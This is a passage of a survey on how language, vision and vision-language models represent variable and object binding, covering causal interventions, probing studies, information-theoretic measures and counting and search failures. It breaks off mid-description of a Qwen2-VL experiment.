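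## How language models keep track of which attribute belongs to whom

A language model that continues "Box A holds an apple, box B holds a banana. Box B holds the" with "banana" must have represented which fruit is in which box, but the answer alone does not show how. Researchers could train a probe, a small model that extracts a given kind of information from a network's activity, and might find that the vector for "banana" contains information about box B. But the language model might not use that information.

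A causal intervention tests whether it does:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the vectors for every token at every layer.
2. Do the same for a second prompt, "Box A holds a pear, box B holds a plum".
3. Return to the first prompt, replace the vectors for "banana" with those for "plum", leave the rest alone, and ask what each box holds.

If the model now answers that box B holds a plum and box A still holds an apple, the vectors at that one token determine its answer about box B, but if it still answers "banana", they don't. The hard part is choosing two prompts for which rival hypotheses predict different answers.

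### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the first detailed account of binding in language models in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They worked mainly with LLaMA-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and used prompts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either capital. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives.

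One hypothesis is that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, called a binding identifier. If a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

One property is factorizability, which means that the vectors at each token contain only that token's own content and its tag. Replacing the vectors for Alice's country with those for the first country in another prompt should therefore change the model's answer about Alice to that country and leave its answer about Bob unchanged, and it did. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors for both Alice and her country, the model answered correctly about the new person. When asked about Alice, it gave the possible answers roughly equal probability.

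The other prediction is position independence, which means the model should match tags, not locations in the text. LLaMA represents location separately at every layer, so researchers can make a token's vectors appear to be somewhere else. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent locations of the two names until they had swapped. The model's answers hardly changed, whereas if binding depended only on location, the model would have placed Alice in Bangkok. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it made later countries more likely whichever person the question was about, so it looks like a general bias rather than a change in binding.

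They then tested whether the model simply adds the tag to the content:

$$v(\text{France}, 1) = f(\text{France}) + b(1), \qquad v(\text{Thailand}, 2) = f(\text{Thailand}) + b(2).$$

Nobody can observe $b(1)$ or $b(2)$ directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Subtracting the first country's average vector over 500 prompts from the second country's cancels the contents and leaves $b(2) - b(1)$. Adding this difference to France's vector and subtracting it from Thailand's should swap their tags. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

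| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row is the most convincing evidence that the answers depend on whether the tags match, because changing twice as much activity brought the right answers back.

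Language models can bind by addition, rather than by multiplication as tensor products do, because each token has its own vector. If the model added the vectors for a tagged apple and a tagged banana, swapping their tags would not change the sum. Binding identifiers therefore avoid the superposition catastrophe only while the tagged items stay in separate vectors.

### Three ways to find the answer

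*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes later work suggesting that tags record order, so that the first pair gets the first tag, the second pair gets the second, and so on. This is compatible with position independence because the model has already written the tag into a token's vector by the time researchers change the token's apparent location.

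Order works well as a tag when there are only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine open models on lists of up to 20 pairs. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival, and two of them did the full set of ten tasks.

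They compared three mechanisms for retrieving an answer. In one of their examples, the first prompt lists four people and what each loves (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, in that order) and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt has a different list (Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea) and asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. Each mechanism predicts a different reply to the question about Tim:

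| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the item "pie" itself | pie |
| None of these | nothing relevant | tea |

The lexical mechanism looks up the name in the question, as most people would expect. The reflexive mechanism is less intuitive, and exists because a token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot include information about tea, so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, the word "tea", which comes later in the sentence, carries a pointer to Tim. The word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer, and the final token uses it to find "Tim".

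Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the copied vector contained the answer "pie" or only a pointer to it. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. Copying the vector did not make the smallest Gemma model answer "cod", but copying from one layer later did, so the model could say "cod" after retrieving it. The earlier vector must have held a pointer whose target was missing from the first prompt.

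They also blocked specific attention routes in the same model. When the answer came before the queried word in the list, blocking attention from that word in the question to its earlier occurrence reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after it, blocking attention from the queried word to all the list items still left accuracy at 90%. The lexical mechanism uses only the queried word itself, whereas the reflexive mechanism must first retrieve its pointer.

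### Why the middle of a list is difficult

When the list had 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's answers. Many of its other answers named an item from a nearby group, which suggests that the model tracked position only approximately.

The reason seems to be that the model has a limited ability to give each position a distinct code. Probes could easily separate the vectors of the first and last groups from the rest, but those of the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more as the list got longer. Overlapping roles cause the same kind of interference in tensor products.

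Gur-Arieh and colleagues captured the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on $i_P$. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each favour exactly one group. The width $\sigma$ and the weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ all vary with position.

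The formula's predicted probabilities scored 0.95 for agreement with those of the smallest Gemma model, where 1 means identical. An account with only a precise positional mechanism, the prevailing view until then, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. This failure was easy to miss in earlier studies, because a list of two pairs has a first and a last pair but none in between.

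With 10,000 tokens of unrelated text between the groups, information about position nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long documents. People also remember the beginnings and ends of lists best, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

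### How training produces binding

In the variable-assignment experiment by Wu and colleagues, a transformer first learned a shortcut and then a general method. The experiment also shows where a trained network can keep its bindings. Given the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", the network finds z by passing the 8 along the chain, copying it to the "b" on the right of the second line and then to the "q" on the right of the third. Each step happens in a slightly later layer. One attention head in layer 8 performs both the second and third steps, which suggests that the information has a similar format in both.

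At each of these tokens, the network stores the variable's name and its value in different parts of the same vector. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that carried the number and 26 that carried the name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. The arrangement resembles the addresses and values of computer memory. The account is incomplete because, in programs with four-step chains, the researchers lost track of the number after the second assignment, although the network still answered correctly.

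Binding appeared late and suddenly in that experiment. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation based on how attention learns. Suppose a token can attend either to the variable it needs or to a common symbol such as "=". If the variable gets weight $A$ and the symbol gets $1-A$, the signal that adjusts the variable's score is proportional to

$$A(1-A).$$

When the scores are equal, the product is 0.25. If the symbol's score is higher by 5, $A$ and the product are both about 0.007, which makes the signal about 38 times weaker. Common surface patterns are easy to learn, so attention settles on them early, and the variable gets too little of the signal it needs. Once the errors on surface patterns have shrunk, attention becomes less concentrated on them and binding can develop quickly.

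In a small transformer trained on code, the signal at variable names stayed low while the network was making many errors, then rose sharply as performance improved. The theory also explains why training a model on written-out intermediate steps helps. Because each step has its own correct answer, the network gets a direct signal about each binding instead of a faint one from the final result.

### Learning from images

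Training data affects which mechanism a network learns, as well as when. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer on descriptions such as "red circle and green triangle", each followed by a list labelling the shapes, such as A for the circle and B for the triangle. The transformer then had to output the label of the red shape. It learned to do this perfectly with up to eight shapes, but with more than eight its accuracy averaged 37.2%.

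The researchers next trained the network on pictures of the shapes, then on a mixture of pictures and text, and never used more than eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer lists of text was now 69.5%. Interventions like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the text-only network had relied almost entirely on position, while the network trained on images matched colours and shapes by content. Probes of the text-only network found little information about a shape's colour at the token for that shape. That network could answer correctly without representing "green circle" as a unit, because it only had to match the second description to the second place.

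Buzeta and colleagues think images discourage this shortcut because a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help predict the answer. Images may also help by getting the network used to longer inputs, since each picture takes up many tokens. To test this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the text. Accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5% without images and 83.6% with them, so longer inputs explain only part of the gain.

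Larger models show the same tendency. The ratio of content-based to positional retrieval was 1.82 in Qwen 3 and 2.46 in its vision-language version, but the difference was much smaller for Qwen 2.5 (1.22 and 1.28). These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because the released versions may differ in ways other than their exposure to images. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examines how the balance between position and content also depends on the method a model uses to encode word order.

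### Abstract rules

The tasks so far require a model to find a value given in the text. Marcus's experiments instead tested whether infants could recognize a pattern such as ABA in syllables that had never occurred together. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a similar problem to Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained two complete examples of either ABA or ABB, made of randomly chosen words, and the first two words of a third. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

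They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. Suppose the prompt is "cat, rock, cat; lamp, tree, lamp; shoe, milk":

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the two before it. Their output mostly represents which earlier word it matches, not what the word is. "Cat" and "lamp" both become A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these variables to predict that the next item is another A.
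3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that fills A in the current example, and the model answers "shoe".

Yang and colleagues separated variables from words by using pairs of prompts such as "cat, rock, cat" and "rock, cat, cat". Both end with the same word, but "cat" is A in one and B in the other. Copying the output of the early heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the first prompt's rule. Disabling the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when nearly all of them were disabled.

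Llama clearly learned something very like an operation over variables. This doesn't completely settle Marcus's argument, because every word in the test was already in Llama's vocabulary and had a vector shaped by training. The infants heard syllables that hadn't appeared earlier in the experiment, though they may have heard them before it.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch to find out when such variables develop. They estimated the difference between the internal codes for A and B, used it to change one code into the other, and measured how often the network switched to the opposite rule. The table gives this rate for networks that had just learned the task.

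| What varied in training | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that only ever filled one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

Networks with small vocabularies did develop the variables, but only long after they had learned to give the right answers. They relied on a shortcut first, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

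Li and Webb's results on architecture are more surprising, and bear on the classicist objection that attention is already a form of memory addressing. They removed the transformer features that seemed most relevant. One variant did not share weights across positions, and another used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. The intervention still worked every time in both variants. It even worked in networks without attention, and a sign of binding identifiers appeared in such networks on a separate task. This considerably weakens the objection for short inputs. But each problem in the rule task had only five words, and a network without attention would have much more trouble with pairs scattered through a long document.

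### How symbol-like the mechanisms are

A variable in a computer program can hold any value of the right type. Binding identifiers come close to this. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from prompts about capital cities with three pairs each, and put in tags estimated from other tasks:

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| Which fruit each person likes | 80% |
| Which shape has which colour | 71% |
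| Sentence-long biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

A tag from a sentence about green squares can bind Alice to France with accuracy above the 33% expected by chance, though less reliably than a tag from the same task.

A program can also use a variable's value in later steps regardless of where the value came from. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt asked LLaMA-65B questions that required it to work out the capital of a person's country and then find the favourite colour of someone living there. The model got 73% to 79% right. When they swapped the tags of the names or the countries, only 24% to 28% of its answers still fitted the original text, so the later reasoning followed the altered binding. Exoo and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers and variables. The part that does the addition, run on its own with only the vectors for two numbers, added 99.94% of pairs correctly.

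Other properties of variables are only approximate:

- Two symbols are either the same or different, but tags can be more or less alike. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs very similar tags, LLaMA-13B guessed between them.
- A variable's name shouldn't depend on its content. In Llama3-70B, the codes for A and B still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about its form.
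- A program's memory keeps a value until something overwrites it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that a probe at one object's token could read that object's colours only slightly better than those of a second object. After about 16 sentences of filler, the advantage was gone. The models seem to look the binding up again at its source when a question requires it.
- Programs usually have one way of storing variables, but models have several. For multiple-choice questions, Feng and Steinhardt found that a 13-billion-parameter model did not use tags. It combined each option directly with its letter.

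Results also depend on where in the model researchers look. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) found that models' full internal state contains information about who fills which role, but this information is largely missing from the part that translates readily into words.

These models therefore have the core of variable binding. They can attach a temporary label to almost any content, change the label without changing the content, and pass the result to other operations. But thinking of a model as a table of names and values would not lead anyone to expect it to confuse the ninth entry with the tenth. Predicting that error requires the bell curve and the overlapping codes. McCoy and colleagues' view that networks only approximate symbol systems fits these results better than the claim that they contain exact variables or that they contain none.

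### From small models to the strongest ones

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, or much smaller ones trained for a single task. Outside researchers cannot repeat them on the strongest commercial models, because companies do not usually give access to the models' internal activity.

In the LLaMA and Pythia families, exchanging tags had more reliable effects in larger models, and all sufficiently large models used binding identifiers. The mixture of positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval was similar across all nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested. But the positional mechanism became stronger with size in the Qwen family, so the proportions may keep changing as models grow.

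Models differ in the details. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models with about a billion active parameters on four tasks, including remembering which of two people lives in which city. Xu grouped attention heads by what they attend to and disabled one group at a time. No two of the twelve combinations of model and task depended on the same kind of head to a similar degree. The networks that Li and Webb trained also applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B. They rotated the vectors for the two words until the right one was in the position that determines the output, instead of using the second and third groups of heads. Findings about which heads create or read tags may therefore hold for only one model, even if the use of tags is widespread.

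*Slot Machines* (2026) describes a limit on how many bindings one token can hold. The open models it studied have one set of directions for the current entity's traits and another, nearly unrelated set for the previous entity's. They make little use of the second set, and they struggled with a task that probably requires several bindings at a single token. Newer frontier models can do this task. They may make better use of the second set or have found a way around the limit, but it isn't possible to tell which from their answers alone.

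## How much binding information image models hold

An image model has to represent which patches and which features belong to the same object, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, given an image of a red square and a blue circle, a network could group the square's patches correctly and then compress the image into a single vector that no longer shows which shape was red.

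### Patches of the same object

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent which patches belong together. They ran vision transformers on photographs from ADE20K, in which people have outlined the objects. They then trained a probe to predict from the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches whether both patches belonged to the same object.

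The simplest probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. This can't work in general. Suppose the patches of one object score 1 and those of another score 3. Pairs within the first object then add up to 2, pairs within the second add up to 6, and mixed pairs add up to 4. Whatever the scores, mixed pairs end up halfway between the others, so the probe can't rate them below both. A quadratic probe multiplies the vectors instead:

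$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b).$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If patches of one object contain (1,0) and patches of the other contain (0,1), multiplying these vectors gives 1 for two patches of the same object and 0 for two patches of different objects. Attention compares queries and keys in a similar way, so a model could use such a signal to select which patches to combine.

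The quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward. The table shows its accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Model | What it learned to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | produce consistent features for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

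Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, and using a single cut-off on the distance between the two patches' vectors scored 77.2%. Because the four networks have similar designs, Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of binding depends on what a model is trained to do.

Li and colleagues also made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe could tell the identical cars apart. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Weaker position information may explain the change. They prove that a transformer can treat two identical patches differently only if it has information about the patches' positions, and they found that this information became harder to decode late in the network.

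### How far the grouping reaches

Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe can be accurate without the model representing whole objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore took pairs of patches from the same object and measured how the probe's answers changed with distance. For large objects in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability of "same object" was 0.74 when the patches were less than 3 patches apart, 0.60 at 6 to 10 and 0.50 beyond 22. A curve of the form

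$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

fitted the decline well, where $d$ is the distance, $\lambda$ sets the range and $c$ is a floor. On COCO photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The part above the floor therefore shrinks to 37% of its initial size after 5.5 patches and to about 7% after 15. CLIP gave a similar curve.

The probe recognized 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more. The distance between patches explains most of this drop, because at any given distance the results were nearly the same for objects of different sizes.

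Singal interprets the floor as a weaker signal that tracks categories. In support, the probe's rate of mistaking two objects for one was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when they belonged to the same category. The gap was 5 to 6 points for a classifier that only measured how similar the vectors were. But the floor probability of 0.43 is evidence of binding only if patches from different objects score lower at the same distance.

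*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri et al., 2026) removed the advantage of proximity by matching pairs of patches for distance and direction. For example, it compared two patches within one zebra with two patches, equally far apart and in the same direction, on different zebras. Before this matching, proximity alone ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. After matching, the similarity of the patches' vectors ranked the same-object pair higher only 55% to 63% of the time across eight models. The queries, keys or attention weights of each model's best attention head did better, at 62% to 81%.

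Models therefore distinguish individuals of the same kind, but the evidence is clearer in their attention patterns than in their patch vectors. MAE was one of the best models on this test, although Li and colleagues found little binding information in it with their probe, and Singal found almost none. Sabri and colleagues used a smaller version of MAE and different images, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a poor probe score may mean only that researchers tested the wrong part of the model.

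Models also use the shapes of outlines. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) trained same-object probes on images of two identical blobs. The probes did better on blobs with continuous outlines than on blobs whose patches had been rotated or rearranged, but they were far above chance on both. In many of the models, disabling the attention heads that follow continuous outlines weakened the same-object signal, more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones.

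### Binding measured in bits

Grouping patches does not show that a model represents which features go together. To measure this, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use information theory. They define an object as a combination of features, such as "red square". Let $O$ list which combinations are present in a scene, $F$ list which features are present, and $Z$ be the network's representation. Binding information is

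$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z).$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are present, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If there are $N$ equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits, so each bit of information halves the number of possibilities.

Some of this information is only about features. If a scene contains nothing red, for instance, it can't contain a red square. Subtracting the feature information $I(F;Z)$ leaves the part that is specifically about binding:

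$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

Suppose every scene contains a square and a circle. One is red and the other blue, or one is green and the other yellow, and either shape can have either colour. The four possible scenes are equally likely, so $H(O)$ is 2 bits. A vector that lists only the features shows which pair of colours is present, which is 1 bit of information about the objects. That bit is all feature information, so the binding part is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A vector that also records which shape has which colour has 2 bits, so its binding part is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

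Nobody can calculate $H(O \mid Z)$ directly for a large network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with probes. For each possible combination in turn, a probe predicts whether it is present, given $Z$ and the correct answers for the earlier combinations. The probes' total error, in bits, can't be smaller than $H(O \mid Z)$, so subtracting it from $H(O)$ gives a lower bound on the binding information, which a better probe can only raise. This guarantee doesn't apply after subtracting feature information, because a weak feature probe would underestimate that information and too little would be subtracted. In the main experiment, this could inflate the result by at most 1.6 bits.

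### One summary vector or many patch vectors

The main experiment used 8 colours and 8 shapes, which make 64 possible objects. Each image contained 18 different, non-overlapping objects in 6 of the colours and 6 of the shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes are present still leaves about 8 billion possible sets of objects, or 32.9 bits of uncertainty. The choice of colours and shapes adds 7.0 bits, for a total of 39.9. The test images used sets of features and objects that did not occur in the probes' training images.

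DINOv2-Large produces a vector for each image patch, called a spatial token, and one summary token for the whole image. Huang and colleagues probed both kinds of token in the final layer.

| What they probed | Type of probe | Information about objects | Binding beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token | quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
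| Summary token | deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All spatial tokens | attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The attention probe learned a query for each possible object, used it to select patches, and checked their combined vector for that object. When the object was present, the most heavily weighted patch was almost always on it. Because the objects didn't overlap, their features were mostly in separate vectors. This separation avoids the superposition catastrophe, much as the slots in Slot Attention do. The summary token has to represent all 18 objects in one vector, and it loses more than half the information or at least makes it hard to extract.

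The 92.2% does not mean that DINOv2 did all the binding. The original pixels contain all 39.9 bits, since anyone looking at the image can list the objects. Huang and colleagues prove that no later layer can contain more binding information than the image. A network can make that information easier to extract, so the result depends on how much of the extraction is left to the probe. Here the probe learned where to look for each object. Running the same probe on an untrained network would help separate the probe's contribution from DINOv2's.

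### Why multiplication helps

A linear probe could detect a simple conjunctive code, with one direction for each combination, but it found almost no binding beyond features.

A quadratic probe could succeed if the summary token tags its features, as language models do with binding identifiers. For example, red and square might both have the tag (1,0) in one image, while blue and circle both have (0,1). In another image of the same objects, the tags might be swapped. The dot product of the tags for red and square is 1 in both images, but it would be 0 if the square were blue and the circle were red.

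A linear probe can only give each tag a score and add the scores up. Let red's two possible tags score $r_1$ and $r_2$, and square's tags score $s_1$ and $s_2$. When there is a red square, the tags match, so $r_1+s_1$ and $r_2+s_2$ both need to be high. When there isn't, $r_1+s_2$ and $r_2+s_1$ both need to be low. This is impossible, because

$$(r_1+s_1)+(r_2+s_2)=(r_1+s_2)+(r_2+s_1).$$

Huang and colleagues found evidence for the same kind of multiplication in DINOv2, though they did not show that it uses tags. They built a quadratic probe from one matrix for each colour and one for each shape, so that the probes for "red square" and "red circle" shared a "red" matrix. It recovered about 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 when each combination had its own matrix. Most of the information the quadratic probe recovered therefore has a general form that also applies to other pairs of colour and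 shape.

Linear probes can succeed in simpler scenes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes on CLIP's single vector for an image with two objects. On CLEVR, the probes identified the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape. If the probes could detect both colours but not which object had which, accuracy would be about 50%. A control network, trained only to recognize which features were present, scored 66%.

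### Occlusion and real photographs

Huang and colleagues also tested DINOv2-Large on CLEVR scenes while lowering the camera, so that the objects hid more of one another. The share of binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% at the highest camera position to 45.0% at the lowest. These probes used the summary token together with the average of the patch vectors.

Singal found no such effect on grouping patches. In ADE20K, partly hidden objects at first seemed 8 to 10 points easier to group, but the difference almost disappeared after controlling for their size. The two findings are compatible, because the visible parts of an object may still be easy to group even when its shape is harder to recognize or its features are harder to separate from those of an overlapping object. Some of the loss in CLEVR may not be a failure of binding, because one cube was almost completely hidden at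 the lowest camera position.

Real photographs gave similar results. In a set of images labelled with 20 kinds of object and 20 colours, the probes recovered 41.8% of the binding information (beyond the features themselves) from DINOv2-Large and 45.8% from CLIP. These percentages are less certain because Huang and colleagues had to estimate the total uncertainty by assuming that objects occur independently, which is not true of real scenes.

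### Whether models use the information

Image models, like language models, may not use the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this information may be left over from earlier processing. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector with one from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count much less accurately, yet replacing the same object's vector could change the answer from 1 to 2. The study covered one small model and a counting task, but it shows that a probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model uses the information.

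There is some evidence that DINOv2 uses information about which patches belong together. Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. DINOv2's error on its own training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The shuffling may also have disrupted other information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may not cleanly separate binding from other features.

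Sabri and colleagues ran a more precise experiment. In 215 images with several people, they chose a patch on one person and edited the part of its query that directs one attention head to a region of the image, using the corresponding part from a patch on another person. This shifted the head's attention to the second person, while random changes of the same size had little effect. Later heads still attended more to the first person, so the edit changed where this head attended without changing how the rest of the network grouped the patch.

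Image models don't use all the information they hold when matching features to objects. CLIP's image vectors contain enough information to name the colours of two objects, but when Koishigarina and colleagues had CLIP choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time on CLEVR. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about photographs. They estimate that one model had represented both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of its wrong answers, and another in 70.0%. Because their probe could be wrong, they also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds rest on an assumption about how the probe responds when the researchers make the object harder to see.

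## Why vision-language models mix up objects

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Usually, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a language model receives these vectors along with the words of the question. In 2024 the best of these models could describe complicated photographs but often miscounted six or seven shapes. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argued that the binding problem causes such failures.

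### Search and counting in 2024

Campbell and colleagues gave four models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Ultra 1.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4v) search tasks like those Treisman and Gelade had given people. In the easy version, a model had to say whether there was a green circle among up to 50 red ones. All four models were always right, however many red circles there were. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so no single feature identified it. The models were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and much less often as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain these errors, because it made no difference in the easy version.

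The models also had to count sets of 1 to 20 objects. They were very accurate up to about five objects, but much less accurate from six onward. People can recognize about four to six items at a glance and have to count larger sets one by one. Four image generators had a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

Counting was most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. When the objects were identical, the models must have failed to keep the individual objects separate, because swapping colours and shapes between them would change nothing. Marcus raised the same difficulty with the example of two identical cups.

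### Feature triplets

To test for swapped features, Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets in each scene. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X and a green triangle share a colour, and the green triangle and a yellow triangle share a shape. A model that combines features incorrectly might report a yellow X, because the scene contains both yellow and an X.

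The number of triplets grows quickly as more objects share features. If no two objects are identical, each object is the middle member of $s \times t$ triplets, where $s$ is the number of other objects with its colour and $t$ is the number with its shape. Nine objects that cover every combination of three colours and three shapes therefore form 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets, while nine objects that share no colours or shapes form none.

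Campbell and colleagues had models list the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 shapes, then counted the changes needed to correct each list. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets, and so did image generators drawing scenes from descriptions. This is good evidence for binding errors, but it isn't conclusive, because scenes with many triplets were also less varied. The researchers had varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene contained.

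In a separate experiment, GPT-4v had to report every feature of several pairs of shapes. It got everything right in 85% of problems when all the pairs were in one image, and in 100% when the same pairs were shown one per image. So it could recognize the shapes and colours, and failed only when it had to process many objects together.

### The cost of reusing features

Campbell and colleagues explain these results with a theory that Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2021. Compositional codes generalize better than conjunctive ones, but when a network uses the same code for several objects at once, the objects interfere with one another. A system can generalize without this interference by processing objects one at a time, as Treisman thought people do. Marco Nurisso and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off between generalizing and identifying particular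 items.

Under this theory, binding errors are evidence that a model has learned a compositional code, since a conjunctive code would not produce them. Training the model on crowded scenes should reduce these errors only by making its code more conjunctive, which would harm generalization.

The first inference isn't conclusive, because a noisy conjunctive code could also confuse similar objects. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) therefore examined directly how a model encodes objects in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They showed the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B one coloured letter at a time, using four colours and four letters, and averaged the vector for each of the 16 combinations over 81 positions. The vector for a red T should be more similar to that for a red L than to that for a blue L if the code is compositional, but equally dissimilar to both if it is conjunctive.

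The similarities between the 16 vectors had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. A perfectly compositional code would also produce a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so this figure doesn't show that the code is partly conjunctive. Suppose the compositional pattern assigns 1 to identical combinations, ½ to those that share one feature and 0 to the rest, while the conjunctive pattern assigns 1 to identical combinations and 0 to everything else. Over all 16 × 16 pairs, these two patterns have a correlation of 0.63 with each other. Two other open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, also fitted the compositional pattern better than the conjunctive one, though less closely (0.83 and 0.62).

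Haputhanthri and colleagues then gave Qwen images of 50 letters and found that, during a search, it attended mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. They interpret this as interference. But an efficient searcher looking for a green L would also concentrate on green letters and Ls, so the attention pattern alone does not show that anything has gone wrong.

### Finding objects by their position

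Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how Qwen2-VL-7B keeps objects apart. Their model had to complete captions such as "This is an image with a red square and a", when the image also contained a blue circle. It did so in three stages:

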